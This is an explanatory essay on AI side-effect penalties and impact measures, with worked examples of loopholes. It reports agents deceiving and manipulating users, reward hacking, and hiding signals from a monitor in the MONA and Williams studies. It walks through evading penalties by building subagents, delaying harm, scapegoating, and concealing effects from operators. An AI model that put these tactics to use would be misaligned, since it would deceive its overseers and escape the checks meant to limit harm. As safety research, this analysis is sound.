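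Victoria Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) describes a trade-off between three goals for a penalty, which should count delayed effects, avoid causing interference and avoid rewarding bad offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents bad offsetting by removing the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind that designers want. In another of her examples, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default, so the agent would probably be penalized again for stopping.

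Krakovna distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting by their relation to the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. Saving the vase from the belt is the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo it. She proposes going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the result. In Vase, the designers would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back on the belt.

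This solution has its own costs. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of keeping the task complete.
- Many tasks have no final state to reward, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

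The last objection is the most serious, since Turner designed AUP partly to remove that reason. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of the goal, then letting the agent undo everything except those. This works for the door and the vase, but they don't settle how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal.

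Krakovna also proposes a hybrid for tasks with occasional rewards, in which the inaction baseline resets each time the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase would become part of the new baseline as soon as the agent collected its 50 points. An agent on its way to the shop would still have a reason to close the door. Naiff and Goel similarly favour letting an agent offset its effects within a short period. They warn that undoing old changes can be very harmful, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, an agent that built a bridge ten years ago shouldn't remove it now to make the world more like it would have been without the bridge.

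Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, on the grounds that it doesn't penalize an action more than once or penalize doing nothing.

### Pushing an effect past the end of the measurement

Any penalty that measures effects over a fixed period gives an agent a reason to use impact shunting, the delaying tactic from Turner's list. His 2018 version of AUP divides time into long periods called epochs, and an agent might build a mechanism that holds back an effect until the epoch ends. Turner made the epochs far longer than the plans he wanted the agent to make, so the mechanism would have to delay the effect for a very long time.

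A discount factor has no such cut-off, but it can have the same result. At γ = 0.99, a permanent effect that begins 500 steps from now is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Suppose the agent in the flooded field pumps all the water behind an old embankment, which dries the field at once for a reward of 9.8. The embankment gives way 500 steps later and floods the town, causing 9 units of damage. Discounting reduces this to about 0.06 units in the rollout, so at λ = 1 the plan scores 9.74, compared with 5 for the ordinary pump. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the ordinary pump has an immediate impact of 1 and loses more from any increase. At this discount, the embankment plan scores higher at λ = 1 if the flood comes at least 63 steps later, and at any λ if it comes at least 219 steps later.

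Delay helps the agent here only because the reward comes before the harm. If the field stayed wet until the embankment failed, and the agent discounted its reward at the same rate as the penalty, discounting would shrink both and the agent would choose the ordinary pump. Designers should therefore worry most about plans that earn their reward long before they cause harm.

Intent verification, Turner's test for actions that don't serve the task, should flag a device that the agent builds only to delay an effect. It wouldn't flag the embankment plan, because that plan does what the task requires.

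### Whether an unlimited horizon helps

Designers could raise γ towards 1 so that distant effects count almost fully. This creates a different gap, because the weights in the rollout formula above must add up to 1, and giving more weight to the distant future leaves less for the near future. The table shows what share of its full size each harm contributes to the penalty.

| γ | Permanent harm that starts in 500 steps | Permanent harm that starts in 5,000 steps | Harm that starts now and ends after 1,000 steps |
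|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 61% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 61% | 10% |

At γ = 0.9999, the penalty catches the embankment plan but misses most of a flood that lasts 1,000 steps and then drains away. Turner's 2018 proposal addresses this by calculating both an immediate penalty and a long-term one and using the larger, so effects that fade before the end still count.

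A longer horizon also makes the penalty depend on forecasts that nobody can make well, because small disturbances, such as the butterfly's wingbeat in the earlier weather example, have more time to grow. Even an effect that the agent can forecast may be large enough to outweigh all the others. Naiff and Goel retell Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would then add almost nothing to a penalty that counts displaced mass. Penalties that measure ability are less vulnerable to this problem, as they are with displaced air.

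Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single forecasts, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Running an ordinary pump changes the details of next year's weather but leaves the chance of a storm about the same. Pumping water behind a weak embankment might raise the chance of a flood from 1% to 80%. A penalty that compared probabilities would ignore the first change and count the second. In 2021, they knew of no penalty that did this.

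This approach should work well against deliberate shunting if the agent uses the same model of the world for its plans and its penalty. An agent that chooses a plan because the harm will come late must predict the harm, so the penalty can include it. Harm that the agent doesn't foresee would still escape the penalty, but the agent wouldn't be seeking it out. The protection is weaker if the designers calculate the penalty with a separate, less accurate model, since the agent may predict harm that their model misses.

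Using the agent's own model has a risk too. Naiff and Goel point out that it gives the agent an incentive to alter the model so that its plans appear to have little impact. They found almost no research on this problem.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Instead of adjusting the penalty again, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues start from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across the room can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to do possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state of the world. In a world without randomness, the reward is

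bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the current state. Nᵢ′ is the number it would have needed if it had done nothing so far. β weights future tasks, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If a task would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing, Nᵢ′ is infinite and the task adds nothing to the bonus, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi for later.

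They tested the method in Sushi, in Box and in a different vase world, where the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal and the agent should walk around it. They also used two puzzles where the agent collects coins and may push boxes into places it can't recover them from. The table gives the average number of bad effects per episode. "Exact" agents calculated the bonus directly, and "network" agents estimated it with a small neural network.

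| Added reward | Sushi | Vase in the path | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

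The exact method with a baseline made no mistakes wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The network version ran on that puzzle and cut side effects by about two-thirds, though it made some mistakes even in the small worlds.

Krakovna and colleagues show that in a world without randomness, the method creates the same incentives as an earlier penalty, relative reachability with the inaction baseline. It therefore gives the agent a reason to close the door, but depends on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. They prove that it avoids interference only when there is no randomness. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere in the cases where this would happen, and should avoid breaking the vase in the rest. To do this, it would have to know which case it is in, and the researchers don't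 know how to arrange that outside a simulation.

The bonus can also fail to reflect slow harm, because the formula assumes that the agent starts the next task immediately. If a task takes 20 steps and the embankment will hold for 500, the agent can finish before the flood, so the flood doesn't reduce the bonus for that task. Designers could have some future tasks start much later, but they would then have to decide how much later, which again means choosing a horizon.

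Robotics researchers have used a similar idea without presenting it as a general definition of impact. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot moved blocks between coloured regions, one task at a time. A planner that ignored later tasks put a spare block in the blue region, then had to move it when the next task needed that region. The anticipatory planner estimated how much work likely future tasks would take and put the block in a free region instead. This works when designers know roughly which tasks to expect.

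### Training without a long horizon

Designers can also change how the agent learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that come many steps later, so the agent can learn to take a step now whose only purpose is to make a loophole pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and each action earns

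immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of the action's long-run usefulness, made without observing its consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their causal model of training, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

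They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests followed by poor code. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

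In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

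The third setting, a grid world called Camera Dropbox, is closest to impact shunting. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode if it sees this. The agent can earn 2 points by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both in. Agents trained over long horizons learned to do this, but those with a one-step horizon didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its job, but they could still find one at which it did so without blocking the camera.

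If a penalty stops counting after 100 steps, the agent can still collect later rewards without being penalized for later harm. Training with the same cutoff also removes the incentive to pursue those later rewards. In the flooded field, weakening a dam today brings no reward today, so an agent trained with MONA would do it only if the overseer approved. The embankment plan is harder to prevent because it dries the field immediately. If the overseer doesn't notice that the embankment is weak, the agent will choose that plan. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve cases where a single bad action earns a high reward.

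MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. The paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, for which it says monitoring and patching are usually enough. It adds that patching requires people to notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent and replace the running system, all before serious damage occurs. When harm is slow, it is especially difficult to notice the behaviour and to finish the fix in time.

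The protection can be lost if designers try to improve the approval by showing the overseer what actually happened. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as approval, the hidden signals came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training in that grid world. It also introduced several ways to learn the approval automatically, as a first step towards finding out how much an overseer can rely on outcomes before the protection disappears.

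### Which loopholes closed and which moved

Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent closed the interference loophole for natural processes, provided the agent can predict them. That fix doesn't depend on a list of events, so a more capable agent shouldn't find a similar event that the fix doesn't cover. The stepwise baseline also closed the loophole of offsetting after a task, but only by removing the agent's reason to close doors and brake at red lights. Designers can restore that reason by returning to the inaction baseline, but they then need a task reward that keeps the agent from undoing the task's result.

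Each patch has moved the loophole for delayed effects. The simplest stepwise baseline misses effects that take more than one step to appear. Rollouts miss effects that appear after the rollout ends or that discounting makes negligible, and a penalty with an unlimited horizon misses effects that its forecasts fail to predict. An agent has to plan further ahead to exploit the loophole after each patch, so these patches may be enough for an agent that does short tasks in a familiar place. They offer much less assurance for an agent that can predict the distant future better than the people who design its penalty.

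## Whether a penalty can count effects that run through people and other agents

In the flooded field example, one patch exempted other people's actions from the penalty, so the agent persuaded an engineer to order the diversion. When the designers removed the exemption for people the agent had influenced, the agent built a machine instead. Alex Turner had the same difficulty when repairing his earlier impact measure, and his 2018 post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* presents it as a possibly fundamental trade-off.

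### Counting what people do, or exempting it

Suppose an agent has to clear a table with a vase on it. A person in the room dislikes the vase and has a 50% chance of breaking it if the agent slides it within the person's reach. The penalty counts a broken vase as 4 units and nothing else, and λ is 1.

| Plan | Reward | Expected damage | Score if the penalty counts what the person does | Score if it doesn't |
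|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the vase aside | 6 | 2, by the person | 4 | 6 |
| Slide it aside and lock the person out | 5.5 | 0 | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Talk the person into breaking it | 7 | 4, by the person | 3 | **7** |
| Break it | 7.5 | 4, by the agent | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the penalty counts the effects of the person's actions, the agent locks the person out, giving up a little reward to keep the vase safe. This incentive to stop people and other processes from changing the world is called clinginess. If the penalty exempts those effects, the agent talks the person into breaking the vase. Getting someone else to cause an effect so that the penalty doesn't apply to the agent is called scapegoating. Designers who think the person is free to decide about the vase want the agent to slide it aside and leave the person alone, but neither penalty produces that behavior.

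In Turner's version of the exemption, the agent forecasts how people would respond to its plan, compares each step with stopping just before it, and counts each of its own side effects exactly once. Turner assumed the agent can predict everything perfectly and identify every other agent. Even then, the measure becomes useless to the extent that the agent can manipulate people, for example by threatening them.

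The obvious patch is to count people's actions only when the agent has manipulated them, but Turner couldn't find a way to identify those cases without a judgement about values. An agent might start a forest fire, persuade someone to start it, predictably provoke someone into starting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone starting it. In each case, the fire wouldn't have happened if the agent hadn't acted. He asked how a formula could distinguish forcing a person to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which the person decides to break one.

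Victoria Krakovna was less sure that counting people's reactions leads to clinginess. She noted in the comments that restraining people is itself a large effect, so the penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence over them. In the vase example, the agent stops locking the person out if the penalty counts the lock as more than 1.5 units. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" without strongly encouraging offsetting.

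Krakovna suggested that the real trade-off might be between preventing offsetting and preventing manipulation. The stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting but can miss manipulation, because by the time a person acts on the agent's suggestion, the person's action is already part of the baseline. The older inaction baseline counts the manipulation, but it can also count ordinary human activity as a side effect. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, the baseline contains no people, so everything people do afterwards is a deviation from it.

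### What the sushi test establishes

A few months later, Turner argued that AUP avoids the dilemma. AUP counts changes in the agent's own abilities, so it doesn't matter who breaks the vase if the agent loses the same ability either way. *Towards a New Impact Measure* claims that AUP "clearly" gives the agent no incentive for scapegoating. But if AUP used a forecast of the person's response, it would also count the 50% risk from sliding the vase aside, which would give the agent a reason to lock the door. Turner relied on intent verification to prevent this, since locking the door doesn't help clear the table.

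His evidence against clinginess included the Sushi grid world from the previous section. The task gives the agent no reason to touch the dish, so passing the test shows that the penalty doesn't give it one either.

The person in Sushi doesn't respond to anything the agent does, so replacing them with a shredder at the end of the belt wouldn't change the test. The agent also can't persuade the person to do anything, so the test provides no evidence about scapegoating.

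A penalty can even pass a test because it has no effect. Krakovna and colleagues tried a simple penalty based on how hard it has become to return to the starting state. In Sushi, the agent can't return to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. The agent therefore acts as if there were no penalty, and it leaves the dish alone most of the time.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent could gain by resisting people. An off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, versions of relative reachability and AUP that counted only losses of ability let the agent disable the switch, while versions that also counted gains prevented this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about improvements that people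 want.

### Influence over the operators

An agent can also lower its measured impact by influencing its operators, who choose its tasks, may decide which effects the penalty should ignore, and react to what it does.

If the penalty adds up over a year of tasks, the agent scores better when its operators ask it for reports instead of repairs, so it has a reason to talk them out of repairs. Designers could calculate the penalty for each task separately, but the agent might then use one task to prepare for the next. It could build something whose effects would count as part of the baseline when the next task began.

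Exempting a task's welcome effects creates a similar problem. If operators approve each exemption separately, the agent gains by persuading them to approve more, or by choosing harmful effects they are likely to exempt by mistake. In the flooded field example, one mistaken exemption for the diversion would cut its measured impact from 9 to 0.

A penalty that counts people's reactions also encourages concealment, one of the tactics on Turner's list. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that paints cars pink and then obscures people's vision so they don't see the new colour. In a more extreme version, the AI alters its programmers so they behave exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. A misleading report could serve the same purpose without requiring such abilities.

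### Removing the reward for influence

Designers could stop trying to measure how much an agent has changed someone's mind and make sure that it gains nothing from the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are their example. The agent then scores each action a by

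score(a) = E[U(a, Z₀)]

U is the total task reward, E is the expected value, and Z₀ is how the delicate part of the world would have developed if the agent had taken some default action. The agent gets no credit for results that depend on having changed the delicate part, so it has no incentive to control that part. It still gets credit for everything else that action a brings about.

In the paper's small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Under that calculation the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

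If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. They regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases. It also shows that the method gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

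In the flooded-field example, the method removes the reward for persuading the engineer. That plan has a reward of 9.6 only because the engineer changes their mind. The method has the agent calculate its reward as if the engineer's opinions had developed without its influence. In that calculation, nobody orders the diversion, the field stays wet and the plan gets no reward. The agent therefore runs the pump, and the designers don't have to decide how many units of impact a changed opinion is worth.

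### Influence that nobody intends

An agent with no reason to influence people may still influence them a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty.

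All three versions of the method reduced the drift in preferences but didn't eliminate it. They did no meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. Researchers can show that something is unstable by finding one counterexample, but they have no general way to prove that it is stable. People's views, for example, are unstable if the articles that interest them most also radicalize them, because a recommender that optimizes only for clicks will then radicalize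 them as a side effect.

Other difficulties are practical. Designers need a causal model of how the agent's actions affect people. Beyond a single step, they generally can't learn the necessary quantities from experiments alone, so they have to simulate them or make further assumptions. They also have to observe beliefs, at least partly, and decide which ones are delicate.

Some useful work consists of changing people's beliefs. If designers treat a student's beliefs as delicate and reward a tutoring program for the student's test results, the program gains nothing by teaching. The designers would have to exempt the beliefs the lesson is meant to change, and the program could then mislead the student about those beliefs.

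A side-effect penalty could limit the unintended influence that this method leaves, but the designers would again need to measure influence. The combination is still better than the penalty alone, because the agent would no longer search for ways to benefit from influence the measure missed.

### What happened when models trained on user feedback

The worry about manipulation applies even to AI that isn't very advanced. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. They generated about 128,000 different opening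 situations.

In the booking setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. During training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or raise doubts about whether the user should go. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because those users rewarded it for agreeing.

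Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans. It behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so the problem would be hard to notice in a random sample of conversations.

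They then tried two kinds of mitigation. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set. But it improved the models' results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made them look safer than they were.

The other mitigation worked more like a patch. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered out conversations in which it judged the behaviour harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four main versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Some of this steering also appeared without the filter, so the filter probably left it as the best remaining way to avoid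 a bad rating.

The filter could recognize the harm in the therapy and political settings, and it removed much of the worst material there. But the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

These are early results on small models. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but their experiments had no real users, and they call one of the settings unrealistic because users who took the harmful advice were happy with the outcome. They cite a concurrent study with real people, by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince evaluators of wrong answers. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to test this.

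None of the models had a side-effect penalty, but the experiment is relevant to a penalty that relies on people reporting harm, because an agent could reduce those reports in the same way the models reduced bad ratings.

### How a subagent can escape the penalty

Turner expected AUP to treat creating a powerful new agent as about as large an impact as becoming that agent. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020 that this isn't always true. In the grid world of his post *Appendix*, a robot earns reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Glowing squares along the way would permanently enable a robot to teleport. The designers don't want that, so they add an auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that the first robot can reach only by teleporting.

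The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. Moving closer would increase its ability to reach the red button, and moving away would reduce it. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest glowing square. That is the behaviour the designers wanted. But the robot has a quicker plan if it can find suitable parts nearby:

1. It assembles a second robot, always staying two moves from a glowing square, so that its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change.
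2. It gives the second robot a fixed program before it attaches the legs. If it could still change the program later, it might gain power through the second robot, and the penalty would count that.
3. It switches the second robot on and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. The stepwise inaction baseline compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero from then on.
4. The second robot walks to a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it.

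If the reward required the first robot to be on the button in person, the second could carry it there.

Inaction rollouts make this harder, because the penalty for switching on the second agent then includes a forecast of what it will do. But the penalty still measures what the first agent could achieve in that future, so the second agent can avoid the penalty by helping or hindering the first just enough to keep those abilities at their old level.

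The machine in the flooded field could do this. For example, the agent could program it to divert the river but to respond if the agent ever pursues one of the three auxiliary goals from the earlier AUP example.

| Auxiliary goal | Agent's ability without the machine | What the machine would do if the agent pursued the goal | Agent's ability with the machine running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply water to the town | 10 | return the river to its old course | 10 |
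| Grow wheat on the field | 2 | flood the field again | 2 |
| Deliver goods by truck | 8 | hand over enough fuel | 8 |

The agent never pursues any of these goals, so the river stays diverted and the town has no water. The measured impact is still zero, so the plan scores 9.4 at any λ, while the ordinary pump scores 4.5 when λ is 10. AUP would have penalized a machine that simply diverted the river, because that would have reduced the agent's ability to supply the town. It doesn't penalize this one because the agent could still supply the town but chooses not to.

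Armstrong admits that the construction becomes harder when the designers use many auxiliary goals, since the second agent has to balance all of them at once. One reader suggested that the penalty might rule out building a powerful general agent, because doing so could change the first agent's abilities too much. Armstrong answered that the second agent only has to be clever enough to compensate, and that the first agent's penalty only has to be smaller than it would be if that agent did the job itself.

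### Which penalties the construction defeats

Armstrong's result depends on the baseline and on the kind of change the penalty counts. *Subagents and impact measures* summarizes his conclusion that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. The table gives his findings in more detail.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
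|---|---|---|
| Changes in many features of the world | fails | holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities, as in relative reachability | fails | holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities, as in AUP | fails | mostly fails |

Relative reachability with the inaction baseline remains effective because the agent can't permanently give up its own options. It must either keep them or have a subagent that would restore them on request. This protection is limited, since a machine that could return a diverted river to its old course preserves the agent's options even if nobody ever tells it to move the river back.

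AUP loses more. With the inaction baseline, the subagent still can't freely change what the auxiliary goals measure, but it can gain the power to do so. In the teleporter world, it can learn to teleport as long as it doesn't press the red button. Turner introduced AUP to limit power, so this removes much of its purpose.

The construction doesn't require a second agent. Suppose a robot would gain the ability to press a red button by driving past it. If the robot first locks its wheels so that it can't turn, it can drive past without gaining that ability. More generally, Armstrong points out that an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices. A ban on building subagents would therefore be only a narrow patch.

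### Repairs and what they cost

Designers could include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. The first robot might reach the blue button by rolling a boulder at it. Armstrong asks what it would mean to calculate how well the boulder could press the red button if it decided to. A subagent with a completely fixed program has no more choice than the boulder, so a definition that excludes boulders may also exclude dangerous machines.

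In the comments under Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna proposed changing the auxiliary goals instead. The red-button goal could count a press by anyone, and the designers could add goals that any active subagent would be likely to affect. For example, one goal could reward any state of the world other than the one before the subagent existed. With rollouts, the penalty would then include the subagent's effects without anyone having to identify the subagent.

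Armstrong replied that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the safe plans that the designers want. A subagent can control the auxiliary goals very precisely, so building one might still be the useful plan with the smallest penalty. Krakovna's change could also bring back clinginess. If a button press counts no matter who makes it, and the agent's work makes a person more likely to press the button, the agent has a reason to keep that person away.

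Turner's later version of AUP replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. Building a subagent that keeps the first agent weak would then seem self-defeating. Ofer, an alignment researcher, and Armstrong found a way around this using the same trick as the delay device described earlier. The subagent's program makes both agents wait a turn if the first agent finishes building it on time, but not if the first agent paused for a turn during construction. Building and pausing therefore leave the first agent equally able to achieve its goal, so the penalty is zero throughout.

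Turner acknowledged that the subagent problem had remained after all his other improvements and might therefore be harder to solve. He still expected a solution, partly because he had fixed earlier problems that people thought would doom AUP. Those fixes give some hope that the formula can be improved further, but the subagent problem came back after he changed the goals, which suggests that the choice of goals wasn't its main cause.

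### Two AIs that each count their impact as zero

Agents can also escape a penalty without building anything or manipulating anyone. Armstrong noticed this with two AIs that have the same task, where each will take over if the other stops. Suppose they jointly divert the river. Each predicts that the other would divert it anyway, so each calculates its own impact as about zero, although together they cause 9 units of damage. Even a tiny reward for taking part would outweigh the penalty.

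An agent could create this situation by building a backup during one task and using it as an excuse in the next. Designers might try to prevent this by counting effects across tasks, but that would again give the agent a reason to influence which tasks it gets.

The designers could also use a baseline in which both AIs do nothing. The measured impact would then be 9, but they would need to know about every possible backup. People can be backups as well. Turner noted that if an AI did nothing, its developers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. A realistic forecast of inaction might therefore include a replacement that does the same job, so even a lone AI's measured impact could be close to zero.

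Turner suggested that a solution might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. A participant's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could join. Either AI adds 9 units if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each is responsible for 4.5, which is much better than zero. But with ten identical AIs, any of which could divert the river alone, each share falls to 0.9. An agent could reduce its own share by building more backups, unless the designers also made it responsible for the backups' shares.

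### Whether one repair could close them all

Scapegoating, subagents and backups all exploit a penalty that refers to one particular agent. Such a penalty counts what that agent does or could do, or how the world would differ without it, and misses harm that comes about in other ways. Armstrong calls these measures indexical. He proposes instead counting changes in the world no matter who causes them, and comparing the result with a world in which the agent was never switched on.

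This single rule would cover both the engineer and the machine in the flooded field. It would also cover backups if the baseline left out every AI that might do the job. So these loopholes are related closely enough that one patch could close several, which is more than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

However, the repair makes the agent responsible for everything people do differently because of the agent's actions, which brings back clinginess. It also loses the stepwise baseline's protection against offsetting, and it lets an agent gain a great deal of power as long as the agent doesn't use it. Operators could still exempt the wrong effects, because their decisions would change what the penalty counts.

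Path-specific objectives could remove some of these incentives. If the agent calculated both its reward and its penalty as if people's beliefs and choices had developed without its influence, it would gain nothing by persuading them or locking them out. But the penalty would then ignore harm that people do because of something the agent told them by mistake. Designers couldn't treat machines this way, because an agent that got no credit for what its machines did would have no reason to switch on the pump. Designers would have to decide which kinds of influence over people the agent should be held responsible for, a value judgement Turner had hoped a definition of impact could avoid.

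## Whether the patch cycle can end: what the mathematics shows

Designers have closed some loopholes for good, but other repairs, such as counting what people do, have brought old problems back. Whether the patch cycle must stop is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what counts as stopping. It could mean any of these:

- No loophole remains, so no harmful plan would score higher than the best acceptable one.
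- Loopholes remain, but this agent can't find them.
- The agent can still exploit a loophole, but the harm it can do is small.
- The agent does nothing.

### Why doing nothing is the cheapest ending

Suppose doing nothing scores 0, no plan has a task reward above R, and every other plan has a measured impact of at least m, where m is greater than 0. The agent will then do nothing whenever

λ > R / m

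because every other plan scores less than 0. If the plan set is finite and every plan except doing nothing has some measured impact, m is the smallest of those impacts, so a large enough λ always exists. With a highest reward of 10 and a smallest measured impact of 0.1, any λ above 100 is enough. (If there are infinitely many plans, their measured impacts can come arbitrarily close to 0, and there may be no such λ.)

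Designers can get this result without knowing which plans are harmful, even with a very poor impact measure. However, leaving the agent switched off would achieve the same result with less effort.

Requiring complete safety can also rule out any gain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* considers a person who can switch a robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of something its objective omits to make a tiny gain on that objective. The paper proves that the person can't guarantee a better result than switching the robot off immediately, which gains nothing. To guarantee anything better, designers have to assume something about how the robot behaves.

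### What would count as small harm

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines a scale for the harm that remains. The scale runs from the baseline value, which is how good things would be for people if nobody deployed the agent, to the orthogonal value, which is how good they would be if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want. The further an agent moves the world towards the orthogonal value, the more it undoes what people have built up.

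Suppose a valley is worth 100 to its inhabitants as it is and would be worth 0 if the same materials were arranged arbitrarily. An agent that leaves it worth 99 has done harm, but has moved its value only 1% of the way to 0, the orthogonal value. The guarantee for the calibrated λ also limits harm in this sense, but only on average.

A small error in the agent's score doesn't ensure small harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate state on the way to a goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the agent then spends about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing, for an average of about 0.1 points a step. If the designers mistakenly give 1 point a step for being in the intermediate state, the agent scores about ten times more by staying there, so it never reaches the goal. Designers therefore can't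 judge a patched penalty only by the size of the remaining error.

### Counting patches on a fixed plan set

Call a harmful plan *open* if it scores higher than the best acceptable plan. There is a simple bound on the number of patches if three conditions hold:

1. The plan set is finite and doesn't change.
2. Each patch closes at least one open plan.
3. No patch opens another harmful plan.

If B harmful plans are open at the start, the designers need at most B patches, since each patch reduces the number of open plans by at least one. The flooded field had four open plans and needed four patches.

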